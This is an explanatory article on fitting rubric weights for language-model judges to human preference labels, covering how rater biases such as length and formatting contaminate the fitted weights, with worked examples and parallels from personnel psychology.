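# Criterion contamination when rubric weights are fitted to human preference labels

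## How rubric weights are fitted to human preferences

A rubric is a scoring scheme that rates a piece of work on separate items, such as "states the main risk", and adds up the results. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays and exams, and AI developers use them to score language models' answers, both to compare models and to supply a reward during training. For each item, a judge, usually a second language model, assigns an item score that records how far the answer satisfies it. The item's weight sets how much it counts towards the total.

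Developers can set the weights by hand or fit them to human preferences. To fit them, they collect cases in which a person chose one of two answers, and an algorithm searches for weights that make the rubric totals agree with those choices. Fitting is attractive because few people can say offhand how much a clear warning should count relative to a tidy layout. The risk is that people are also swayed by length, formatting or a confident tone, even when these don't make an answer better. Personnel psychologists call this criterion contamination, and fitting weights to contaminated choices can build it into the rubric.

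### Two answers, three items

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A explains the risk well, but in one dense paragraph. Answer B has neat headings and a sensible line about calling a doctor, but barely mentions the risk. A judge model scores both answers from 0 to 10 on three items.

| | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
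| States the main risk | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Says when to call a doctor | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Lays the advice out clearly | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Total with equal weights (⅓ each) | 6.00 | 6.67 | −0.67 |
| Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.20 | 5.60 | 1.60 |

With equal weights, B wins. If the risk item carries 60% of the total weight, A wins by a wide margin, even though the answers and item scores are the same.

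*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues against equal weights because several minor items can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping items give credit for the same property twice. It instead estimates each item's importance from the prompt and the list of items, without any record of human choices. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a developer can specify weights directly, estimate them from human preferences, or learn them from another kind of feedback. In that paper's experiments, the model being trained scores candidate answers on the rubric and also ranks them, and a linear fit finds the weights that best reproduce its rankings. The same calculation works with rankings from any source, including humans.

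### From choices to weights

A preference label is a record that a person chose one of two answers to the same prompt. The usual bridge from such labels to weights is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write *S* for the rubric total, the sum of each weight times its item score. The model then gives the chance that a person prefers A as a logistic function of the score difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*S*(A) − *S*(B))))

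When two responses have equal totals, the chance that a person picks A is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. In the ibuprofen example, the chance is 0.34 with equal weights and 0.83 with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives both the logistic formula for preferences and the weighted sum for rubrics. Fitting a rubric means putting the weighted sum inside the logistic function.

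The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' total scores, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explains. Adding ten points to every answer therefore changes no prediction. If A and B score the same on an item, that item doesn't affect the prediction, and the label on that pair gives no information about the item's weight.

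The fitting algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard practice in equivalent terms, as minimising the negative log-likelihood. Suppose a simple version of the algorithm starts from equal weights and the person chose A. The model gave that choice a probability of only 0.34, so the error is 0.66. The algorithm multiplies this error by the column of differences (5, −2, −5) and moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction. This raises the risk weight, lowers the layout weight by the same amount, and lowers the doctor weight by less. If the person had chosen B, each weight would have moved the opposite way. The algorithm repeats these adjustments over thousands of pairs until they cancel out.

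The label records only which response the person chose, so it changes the weights in the same way whether they chose B because the line about the doctor seemed more useful or because the headings looked professional.

Bradley–Terry assumes that a single number captures the appeal of each answer, so it cannot represent the preferences of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* warns that real preferences may not have the structure the formula requires. Using a rubric adds the assumption that this number is a weighted sum of the scores on the rubric's items.

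Most AI papers use "criterion" for a line of a rubric. In personnel psychology, a criterion is an outcome measure that researchers fit weights to or check a score against. From here on, "criterion" has only the psychologists' sense and refers to the set of human preference labels, while a line of a rubric is called an item. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use both senses in *AutoMetrics*. They have a language model generate "criteria" for scoring text, then test the result for "criterion validity", by which they mean correlation with human labels. A criterion in the psychologists' sense is never quite the same as target quality, which is what the rubric's designers want to measure rather than what raters happen to reward.

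### A complete fit: EcomWriteBench

*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from the retailer JD.com, documents unusually well how its rubric weights were fitted. The benchmark has 3,861 writing requests from online retail, covering 69 tasks in 13 categories, including product descriptions, customer-service replies and delivery notices. Its rubric has 37 items, which the paper calls abilities, and each task uses only those that apply to it. Language-model agents drafted the items from each task's instructions and merged duplicates across tasks, then human reviewers corrected the result. The items include both mechanical checks, such as whether the output is valid JSON or within a length limit, and judgments, such as whether a reply sounds warm without sounding like an advertisement.

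Three judge models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave each answer a whole number from 0 to 10 on each item, and the item score is the average of the three numbers. For the fit, each judge scored one answer on one item per call and was instructed to ignore the answer's overall quality. A program scored the items that code can check.

People who work in retail provided the preference labels. Liang and colleagues kept only the 18,780 pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's item scores from the preferred answer's, giving a column of differences like the one in the ibuprofen table. They then divided each item's differences by their standard deviation across the training pairs, so that items with widely spread scores would not dominate the fit just because of that spread.

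In place of the Bradley–Terry likelihood they minimised a squared hinge loss. Call the weighted sum of the scaled differences the preferred answer's lead. The loss for a pair is

max(0, 1 − lead)²

The loss for a pair is zero if the preferred answer leads by at least 1, and otherwise it is the square of the shortfall. Ignoring scaling, if people had preferred A in the ibuprofen example, equal weights would put A behind by 0.67, a shortfall of 1.67 and a loss of 2.78. The weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 would give A a lead of 1.6 and a loss of zero. A pair stops influencing the weights once the preferred answer's lead reaches 1, whereas under Bradley–Terry its influence shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. Both methods favor weights that give a higher total to the answer people chose.

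No weight may fall below zero, so an item can lose all influence but can never count against an answer. The algorithm first fits one global set of weights to all the tasks together, then a set for each category with a penalty for differing from the global weights, and then a set for each task with a penalty for differing from its category's weights. The penalties are meant to help tasks with few labels. With the full data they had almost no effect, since cross-validation selected a strength of zero for the first penalty and only 0.03 for the second. When Liang and colleagues kept just 5% of the training requests, about 11 pairs per task, the best strength for both rose to 3, and sharing information across tasks raised agreement from 78.45% to 84.04%. After fitting, they converted the weights back to the original scale and made them sum to one for each task, so that every total is again a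 mark out of 10.

Liang and colleagues tested the weights by held-out agreement, the share of preference labels not used in fitting that the rubric total predicts correctly. They split the requests within each task into five parts, fitted the weights on four and tested them on the fifth, counting ties as errors. They also tested the weights on a looser set of 39,321 pairs, for which only a majority of the annotators had to agree.

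| Scoring rule | Agreement, unanimous pairs | Agreement, majority pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One holistic judge score | 78.54% | 69.22% |
| Equal weights | 82.52% | 72.71% |
| Fitted, one global set | 85.15% | 75.11% |
| Fitted by category | 87.09% | 76.28% |
| Fitted by task | 88.96% | 77.31% |

Splitting the judgment into items accounts for about 4 of the 10 points between the top and bottom rows, and fitting the weights accounts for the other 6.4. Some of the gain from fitting carries over to tasks whose labels the fit did not include, where global weights beat equal weights by 2.05 points (95% interval 1.16 to 2.95). The reported scores are slightly inflated because they come from the same cross-validation folds used to choose the penalty strengths, but agreement stays within 0.14 points across every strength tried for the global pull.

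The unanimity rule matters more because it discards over half of the pairs with a clear majority, and those are the harder ones. Together, the two columns imply that on these contested pairs the fitted weights agree with the majority roughly 67% of the time and equal weights roughly 64%. The headline figure therefore describes agreement only on pairs where the annotators were unanimous. Requiring unanimity is a sensible way to filter out noise and careless labelling, but it doesn't filter out tastes that all the annotators share.

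The quality of the item scores matters about as much as the weights. With a single judge model, task-level weights reach between 80.58% and 83.06%, depending on the judge, which is about the same as equal weights reach with all three judges.

The weights differ considerably between kinds of task. Liang and colleagues group the 37 items into six families and add up the weight in each. Structure and format have the largest share in food-delivery recommendations (42%) and personalised product feeds (40%). Content and fit to the customer's intent have the largest share in customer service (42%) and product descriptions (41%), and style and language in reminders to buy again (56%) and user reviews (63%). Liang and colleagues attribute these differences to what each task requires. An app shows delivery recommendations in fixed slots, so a badly formed one is useless, whereas the input to a user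 review largely determines its content, so mainly the wording is left to judge.

That reading is plausible for the format weights. The style weights are harder to interpret, because practitioners who enjoy polished prose would produce the same pattern as practitioners who know that it sells. The style figures are also the least stable. When Liang and colleagues resampled the requests 300 times and refitted, the leading family stayed the same in at least 93% of the runs for the four categories led by format or content, in 84% for repurchase reminders, and in only 51% for user reviews, which has only one task. Thin data is probably also a problem within single tasks. In 81 of the 1,069 combinations of task and item, no pair of answers differed by more than half a point on the item, so the labels provided almost no information for fitting its weight.

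### Other fitted aggregators

Several earlier systems also fit human judgments, using different methods. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model nine questions about a dialogue and trains a small neural network on the probabilities of the model's answers. Some of the network's parameters are shared across all 24 human annotators and others are specific to one annotator, so the system predicts how a particular person would rate the dialogue. *HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to split a task into items and sub-items, then maps the item scores to experts' ratings with linear regression, decision trees or a small network. Replacing the fitted mapping with a plain average reduced correlation with the experts on a summarisation dataset from 0.617 to 0.555. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing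 automatic metrics and searches for the linear weights, or the boosted decision trees, that best track human scores.

Newer systems need fewer labels and fewer calls to the judge. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares, a form of regression suited to many overlapping items and few observations, and need fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) obtains all the item scores from one prompt and passes them to a small fitted model. On MT-Bench, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, this raised accuracy from 0.78 for the raw judge to 0.86. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a maximum-margin method to fit weights for items that a language model proposed after comparing chosen with rejected answers.

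Liang and colleagues tested how much the choice of fitting method matters by rebuilding four of these systems on their own data. Agreement was 74.06% for AutoMetrics, 75.58% for MetaMetrics, 82.41% for HD-Eval and 86.34% for LLM-Rubric, compared with 88.96% for their own method. These results should be discounted somewhat because Liang and colleagues were evaluating their own method against systems designed for ratings rather than pairwise choices. A more informative second test gave each fitting method the same item scores. The neural network, boosted trees, random forest, linear regression and partial least squares all scored between 86.1% and 87.0%, about two points below the hierarchical weights. Only a single decision tree did much worse.

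*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, with the items and their scores held fixed, neither changing the weighting scheme nor adding up the scores hierarchically consistently improved results. It concludes that a rubric's success depends mostly on the design of its items. The baseline weights in that experiment were importance ratings from the model that wrote the rubric, so the finding does not contradict the 6.4-point gain from fitting weights to human labels in retail writing. It does suggest that the gain came from using people's choices to set the weights, and the gain was itself measured as agreement with people.

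### Recovering a known point scheme

In one setting, the right weights exist independently of the fit, so it is possible to see whether fitting finds them. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had scored each answer and marked it true or false on every item of a rubric, with 27 items across the four questions. The published data omitted each item's point value, so Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the values by least squares. For each question, they subtracted any manual adjustment from the scores, then found the weights that minimised the squared differences between the resulting scores and the summed weights of the items marked true.

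The fit recovered the point scheme almost exactly on three of the four questions. For a question on why silicon holds its later electrons more tightly, it gave six items weights between 0.95 and 1.03, a full explanation of the link between potential energy and ionisation energy a weight of 1.97, and a partial explanation 0.99. These weights clearly correspond to items worth one point and two points. The R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for, was 0.994 on this question and 0.986 and 0.985 on the other two.

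On the remaining question, about the orbitals in a small molecule, R-squared fell to 0.542. The graders had recognised some answers as correct and given them full marks without going through the rubric. Thirteen answers scored nine out of nine with every rubric item marked false. Rao and Callison-Burch also point to manual adjustments of one or two points on 51 of the 298 answers.

The weights for this question still came out as whole numbers, two items at 2.00 and five at 1.00, which add up to the maximum score of nine. This is at least partly because an answer with every item marked false multiplies every weight by zero, so no choice of weights can bring its predicted score closer to nine. The thirteen holistic grades could therefore worsen the fit without changing the weights. If the graders had instead been generous to answers that also tended to satisfy one item, least squares would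 have raised that item's weight to account for some of the generosity.

The chemistry case is benign because the graders followed a point scheme, which the fit could recover from their scores. Preference labels have no such scheme behind them. A person picks one answer as a whole, and the two answers nearly always differ on several rubric items at once, so whatever influenced the choice can affect the weights fitted to those items. If target quality influenced the choice, the fitted weights estimate how much each item contributes to a good answer. If something else did, it is unclear what the weights measure.

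## Faulty outcome measures in personnel psychology

Personnel psychologists faced this problem long before anyone scored chatbots. An employer gives applicants several tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and manual dexterity, and wants to know how much each should count in hiring. A psychologist takes people the employer has already hired, waits until they have worked for a while, and fits weights so that the weighted total of their test scores predicts their job performance. The measure of job performance is the criterion, and the test scores are the predictors, which correspond to a rubric's item scores.

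Psychologists judge a test by its validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the criterion, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US armed forces measure job performance, illustrates a coefficient of 0.40, which is fairly ordinary, with 400 imaginary workers. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores.

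A validity coefficient is only as meaningful as the criterion used to calculate it, and employers have rarely had a good criterion. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, reviews the usual choices and the complaints about them. Training grades are a poor measure of later job performance. Supervisor ratings depend on the supervisor. Production records and sales figures capture only part of the job, and they vary with working conditions outside the worker's control. By the mid-twentieth century, psychologists had run hundreds of validation studies, and it was becoming clear that they had taken much more care over the tests than over the criteria.

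### The ultimate criterion

Robert Thorndike, a psychologist and army major, met the problem in the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces needed tests to select pilots, navigators, bombardiers and gunners. In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) called the final goal of selection or training the "ultimate criterion". For a gunner, it might be to score as many hits as possible on attacking fighter planes. For most jobs it has several parts. A gunner, for example, also has to help the crew identify targets.

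The ultimate criterion is almost never available. Psychologists reached the combat theatres only late in the war, and the records they found were incomplete and hard to use. They had to rely on immediate criteria, such as whether a cadet graduated from primary flying school, and intermediate ones, such as gunnery scores later in training. Thorndike counted even a superior officer's rating of a man in combat as intermediate, because the Air Forces cared how well the man would perform, not how his superiors would rate him. By the same reasoning, a preference label is an intermediate criterion whenever developers want good answers rather than answers annotators pick.

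Statistics can't determine what the ultimate criterion should be. Thorndike argued that people have to decide this on rational grounds, and that they usually have to judge the available substitutes in the same way. In his example, a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school quite well and yet be useless for choosing combat gunners. He considered irrelevance in a criterion much worse than unreliability. Random error only weakens the relationship between tests and criterion, and a larger sample can compensate for it, but a consistent irrelevant influence can produce a strong, stable relationship with no value.

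### Brogden and Taylor's four faults

In *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but had given little systematic thought to constructing criteria. They distinguished four faults in criteria, which were deficiency, contamination, unequal scale units and distortion. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), briefly defines each.

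A call centre's performance measures could have all four faults. If the centre measures staff by calls per hour and ignores whether callers' problems were solved, its criterion is deficient because it omits part of the job. If the night shift gets easier calls, the same count is contaminated because it reflects the shift as well as the agent. Scale units are unequal when the same step on the scale stands for different amounts of performance. For example, a supervisor might give nearly everyone a 3 or a 4 out of 5 and keep 1 for people about to be dismissed, so the step from 1 to 2 represents a much larger difference in performance than the step from 3 to 4. Distortion occurs when managers combine sound measures with the wrong weights, such as counting speed three times as heavily as solved problems when the business depends on solving problems.

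The National Research Council's examples of contamination and deficiency come from the armed forces. Training grades rest largely on written tests, so they may depend more on verbal ability than the job does, and they may not measure how well people handle equipment. Hands-on tests measure job performance more directly, but they may cover only a small or unusual part of the job, and a person's race, gender or appearance may influence the scorer.

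A hands-on test for Marine Corps riflemen, which the National Research Council also describes, shows how much the weights can matter. The total score gave a weight of 0.60 to basic infantry tasks, 0.25 to live rifle fire and 0.15 to more advanced tasks. Among the basic tasks, land navigation counted three times as much as hand grenades. The aptitude score that the Marines used to assign recruits to infantry jobs correlated 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live fire and 0.02 with grenades. Moving weight from live fire to navigation would therefore tend to make the aptitude test look like a better predictor of performance, even though the riflemen's skills had not changed. Whether that would distort the performance measure or correct it depends on how much each skill matters in a rifleman's job.

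Preference labels can have all of these faults. An annotator who can't check a drug interaction leaves accuracy out of the choice, which makes the label deficient. An annotator who is impressed by headings that add nothing contaminates the label. The label looks the same whether the chosen answer was slightly better or far better, so its units are unequal. Distortion is harder to spot in a rubric than contamination because it involves a real merit. For example, a clear layout makes medical advice more useful, but an annotator can give it too much importance compared with a warning about a drug interaction.

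### When a fault changes the weights

Some faults in a criterion do little damage to fitted weights. The National Research Council, following Brogden and Taylor, states that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictors, and that deficiency is most serious when the omitted part of the job is related to them. Gottfredson adds that bias uncorrelated with the predictors doesn't affect which tests the psychologist selects.

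Suppose a warehouse fits weights for a vocabulary test and a dexterity test to supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors favour the early shift. If the warehouse assigns shifts by lottery, neither test score is related to shift, so the favouritism only adds noise. With enough workers, the two weights keep roughly the right proportion. Now suppose the supervisors favour articulate workers instead, although being articulate has little to do with moving boxes. Articulate people tend to do well on vocabulary tests, so the vocabulary weight rises and the warehouse starts favouring articulate applicants. If the ratings also overlook careful handling, the dexterity weight ends up too low. The National Research Council quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's warning about a faulty criterion that raises the apparent validity of one predictor while lowering that of another.

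The armed forces had long validated their entrance tests against training grades, and Gottfredson reports a common concern that this wasted recruits with nonacademic talent. If verbal ability mattered less on the job than in the classroom, more applicants were qualified than their test scores indicated. In response, the military's Job Performance Measurement Project developed at least 16 kinds of performance measure, including work samples, computer simulations and several types of rating.

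An annotator's habit of choosing the left-hand answer does little harm to a rubric's weights if answers are placed at random, because no item score is then related to position. A preference for headings distorts the weights much more, because an item such as "lays the advice out clearly" will usually score higher when headings are present. The next section gives the size of this effect.

Contamination can also come from the predictor itself. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical-reasoning test and then rates the employee's decision-making. The test score may influence the rating at least as much as the employee's decisions do. The test then seems to predict performance partly because its score affected the performance rating. Preference labels could be contaminated in the same way if annotators saw the judge model's item scores before choosing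 an answer.

Gottfredson points out that the rule is hard to apply in practice, because it is difficult to know whether a criterion has substantial biases and whether those biases are correlated with the predictors.

### What supervisor ratings measure

Psychologists can estimate how much of a supervisor's rating reflects the employee. They usually have several people rate the same person, then see which ratings are correlated. If one rater's marks for a manager tend to correlate across different skills, but not with other raters' marks for that manager, the pattern comes from the rater.

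Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated the sources of variance in ratings of two sets of managers, one of 2,350 and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in the first set and 53% in the second. The managers' general and dimension-specific performance together accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%. Whether the rater was a boss, a peer or a subordinate made little difference.

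Ratings from supervisors alone show a similar pattern. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed supervisor ratings in samples of 392 and 342 employees. Effects related to the rater explained more than 49% of the variance, and general effects more than 27%. Separate dimensions of performance explained only 1% to 11%, so supervisors who rated someone on several qualities were mostly recording the same overall impression several times. A preference label records only an overall judgment, with no separate ratings for each quality.

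Jackson and colleagues also caution against treating every difference between raters as bias. The standard estimate of reliability between two supervisors, 0.52, counts every difference that way. But one supervisor may mostly see an employee with clients while another sees them managing deliveries, and the employee may be better at one than the other. This argument is weaker for preference labels, since annotators normally see the same two answers, though they may still reasonably want different things from them.

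Large rater effects are less of a problem when a single set of weights is fitted to many people's choices, because individual quirks tend to cancel out across raters. Shared bias remains, and Scullen and colleagues' design could not separate it from performance, because it identified performance by what different raters' scores had in common. If all seven raters favoured tall managers, the effect of height would be included in the 21% or 25% attributed to performance. Jackson and colleagues point out more generally that estimates of employees' performance based on what raters share may also reflect other things.

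Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, tested for several possible sources of bias in supervisors' ratings during a study meant to validate an employment test. They examined ratings after one month and again after five. How much supervisors liked a subordinate had a very large association with the rating, independent of the employee's ability. Expectations about the employee's qualifications correlated with ratings at one month but no longer at five. Ethnicity had no association with ratings at one month, but at five months supervisors gave significantly higher ratings to subordinates of their own ethnic group. They found no evidence of sex bias.

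When they controlled for these influences statistically, their estimates of the test's validity fell substantially. Brogden and Taylor's rule implies such a drop if the biases were correlated with test scores, because part of the test's apparent success would have come from predicting whom supervisors would favour. But some of the drop may have occurred because the controls also removed real performance. Supervisors may like people who are helpful and dependable, and those qualities are part of doing a job well.

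### Models of the judge

Other researchers fitted weights to experts' judgments instead of outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes a psychologist at a suicide-prevention centre who estimates from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist learns only occasionally what happened to a caller, so there are no reliable outcomes to fit, but there are plenty of the psychologist's ratings. A regression can predict these ratings from facts about the callers, such as age or previous attempts, and the resulting weights are a model of the judge.

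Surprisingly, the model can predict the real outcome better than the judge it imitates. Judges get tired, bored and distracted, and may rate the same case differently on different days, while the model applies their average policy every time. The price is that a weighted sum loses any skill the judge has in reading unusual combinations of facts. Goldberg gives the balance of the two as

gain in validity = *G* × *E* × (1 − *J*) − *C* × √(1 − *E*²) × √(1 − *J*²)

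*E* measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, and *J* measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. *C* is the correlation between what each sum leaves unexplained, so it captures the judge's valid insight beyond any weighted sum.

Goldberg tested the idea with 29 clinical psychologists, who looked at the 11-score personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the models of the psychologists averaged 0.31. In the formula, *G* was 0.68, *E* was 0.46, *J* was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The models' consistency therefore raised the correlation by about 0.07, and losing the psychologists' insight lowered it by a little under 0.05.

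Weights fitted to the diagnoses reached a validity of 0.46. The model of the judge does worse because its validity is *G* times *E*, or 0.68 × 0.46, and *G* is below 1 whenever the judges' policy differs from the one that best predicts the diagnosis. Collecting more ratings from the same psychologists would estimate their policy more precisely but wouldn't improve it.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, listed Goldberg's result with four other comparisons. In two, students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same graduate students. In another, the Oregon psychology department's admissions committee rated applicants whom the faculty later rated once they were students. The last was a laboratory task in which people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses.

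| Prediction task | Judge | Model of the judge | Weights fitted to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The order is the same in every row, and it also held for nearly all the individual judges. The model did better than 26 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians, all 80 judges at Illinois and 40 of the 41 Oregon students. The faculty ratings are the weakest of the five outcomes, because they are themselves judgments and may have any of the faults that Brogden and Taylor listed.

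In 1971 Dawes explained that a model of a judge has an advantage because it picks out the valid principles that the judge follows imperfectly, as long as the judge's departures from them are not systematically related to the variables under consideration. Errors caused by headaches and boredom meet this condition, so they drop out. But if college quality is one of the variables, an admissions officer who is too impressed by famous colleges violates it. The regression includes the officer's bias in the weight for college quality, and the model then applies that weight to every applicant.

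By 1972 Dawes thought he had been wrong about why the models worked, because random weights with the correct signs did even better on average. The judges' expertise therefore deserves less credit for the models' success. The finding gives no reason to think that a model would remove a judge's consistent errors.

Fitting rubric weights to preference labels produces a model of the judge. The item scores are the facts about each case, the annotator's choice is the judgment, and no outcome enters the calculation. In a later paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes called a linear model proper if its weights optimally predict the outcome of interest, and improper if they come from another source, such as a simulation of a judge's predictions. If the outcome of interest is commercial, the weights in EcomWriteBench, the retail-writing benchmark, are improper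 because they predict which product description retail workers will choose, not which one will sell the product or prevent a return.

Held-out agreement corresponds to *J* in Goldberg's formula, because it measures how well the weights predict the judges. It does not measure *G*, which is how closely the judges' policy matches the best one, so EcomWriteBench's high agreement is evidence only about *J*.

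Pooling annotators doesn't avoid the problem, and it removes much of the model's advantage. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, their correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35, while a model of the average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to improve. The same probably applies to weights fitted to labels on which several annotators agree.

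A developer could argue that people's choices are the outcome, because a chatbot's purpose is to give people answers they like. This is nearly true for a birthday greeting, and weights fitted to choices would then be proper in Dawes's sense. The argument is much less convincing for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, because the annotator may not know which answer would keep the reader safe.

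## How a rater bias enters the weights

Raters' preference for length or headings can leave a rubric's weights unchanged or reverse their order, depending on how that preference relates to the rubric items. The effect is easiest to calculate for least squares, the method that recovered the chemistry point scheme, and most of the result also applies to Bradley–Terry fits.

### The contamination formula

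Suppose an annotator compares answers A and B and, instead of just picking one, gives a number *y* for how much better A is. Write *x* for the column of item-score differences, A minus B, as in the ibuprofen table. Least squares chooses the weights *w* that bring the weighted sum of *x* as close as possible to *y*, measured by the average squared error. At the best weights the remaining errors have no correlation with any item, because otherwise a change to that item's weight would reduce them further. In symbols, the condition is

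Σ*w* = Cov(*x*, *y*), or *w* = Σ⁻¹ Cov(*x*, *y*)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the items, which contains the variance of each item's differences and the covariance between each pair of items. Cov(*x*, *y*) lists each item's covariance with the label. An item can correlate with high labels only because it tends to occur with another item that matters, and multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ corrects for this overlap.

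Now split the label into target quality and a bias *b*, which covers everything else that moves the annotator. If target quality is a weighted sum of the items with true weights *w*\*, then *y* = *w*\*·*x* + *b*, and Cov(*x*, *y*) equals Σ*w*\* + Cov(*x*, *b*). Putting this into the condition above gives

*w* = *w*\* + Σ⁻¹ Cov(*x*, *b*)

The fitted weights equal the true weights plus the inverse of the items' covariance matrix times the items' covariances with the bias. This added term is the set of least-squares weights for predicting the bias from the item scores. The part of the bias that the items can predict therefore enters the fitted weights, and the rest remains as error.

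Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989) derived the same result for survey answers in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*. They could observe the bias term directly because they compared interviews with 418 workers at a manufacturing company to the company's records, and also matched a national survey to Social Security records. Errors in reported earnings sometimes rose with schooling and fell with job tenure. Weights fitted to such reports would tend to overstate what schooling adds to earnings and understate what tenure adds. Rubric developers seldom have comparable records to check their labels against.

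### Noise and bias

Annotators misread answers, lose concentration and click the wrong button. If these errors are random, their covariance with every item is zero on average, so the fitted weights are right on average. In any one sample, the errors will correlate with some items by chance, which scatters the weights around their true values, but this scatter shrinks as more labels are added. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, writes that this kind of error in a linear model lowers precision and R-squared but does not bias the coefficients.

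A systematic taste can be just as harmless to the weights. If annotators like answers that open with a greeting, and greetings are equally common at every level of every item, the covariances between the item scores and the greeting's effect are again zero. Agreement with the labels still falls because the items can't predict that effect, and a shared taste, unlike misclicks, doesn't average out across annotators.

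A rater's taste shifts the weights if it is correlated with even one item. This is the exact form of Brogden and Taylor's rule about contamination. The weights of items unrelated to the bias can also change, because Σ⁻¹ spreads the shift to any item correlated with the affected one.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) examines a higher-stakes case, models that estimate a defendant's risk of offending. These models learn from arrest records, and arrests depend on how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood as well as on what people do there. If a model includes the neighbourhood as an input, the weight on that input partly reflects policing. In the paper's simulation, adding the neighbourhood always improved the prediction of arrests, but it worsened the prediction of behaviour when the neighbourhood had little effect on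 behaviour.

### Accuracy, thoroughness and length

Consider a rubric with two items, accuracy and thoroughness. To keep the arithmetic simple, put the score differences on a standard scale, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and do the same for differences in length. The two items have a correlation of 0.3. Then suppose that

quality = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.3 × thoroughness

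label = quality + 0.5 × length

In this invented but realistic example, length has a correlation of 0.6 with thoroughness and 0 with accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared rubric items that an answer satisfies by including something with items that it satisfies by leaving something out. Across 4,000 combinations of prompt and training checkpoint, success on the first kind rose strongly with the length of the answer, while success on the second had almost no relation to length. Thoroughness is mostly a matter of including things, and accuracy is partly a matter of leaving errors out. As for the raters' taste for length, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried more weight than any other feature in people's ratings of AI responses, although the survey of their priorities did not mention it.

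The bias is 0.5 times length, so its covariance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with thoroughness and 0 with accuracy. Call the shifts in the two weights *s*(acc) and *s*(thor). The formula then amounts to two equations:

*s*(acc) + 0.3 × *s*(thor) = 0

0.3 × *s*(acc) + *s*(thor) = 0.3

The first equation gives *s*(acc) = −0.3 × *s*(thor). Substituting this into the second equation gives 0.91 × *s*(thor) = 0.3, so the weight on thoroughness rises by 0.330 and the weight on accuracy falls by 0.099. The fitted weights are 0.6 − 0.099 = 0.501 for accuracy and 0.3 + 0.330 = 0.630 for thoroughness.

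The weight on accuracy falls even though longer answers are no more or less accurate. Thorough answers tend to be accurate, so the extra weight on thoroughness makes the totals of accurate answers too high, and the fit compensates by lowering the weight on accuracy. If accuracy and thoroughness were uncorrelated, accuracy would keep its weight of 0.6 and thoroughness would rise to 0.6.

Suppose one answer is a standard deviation better on accuracy and the other is a standard deviation better on thoroughness. The more accurate answer scores higher under the true weights (0.6 to 0.3) but lower under the fitted weights (0.50 to 0.63).

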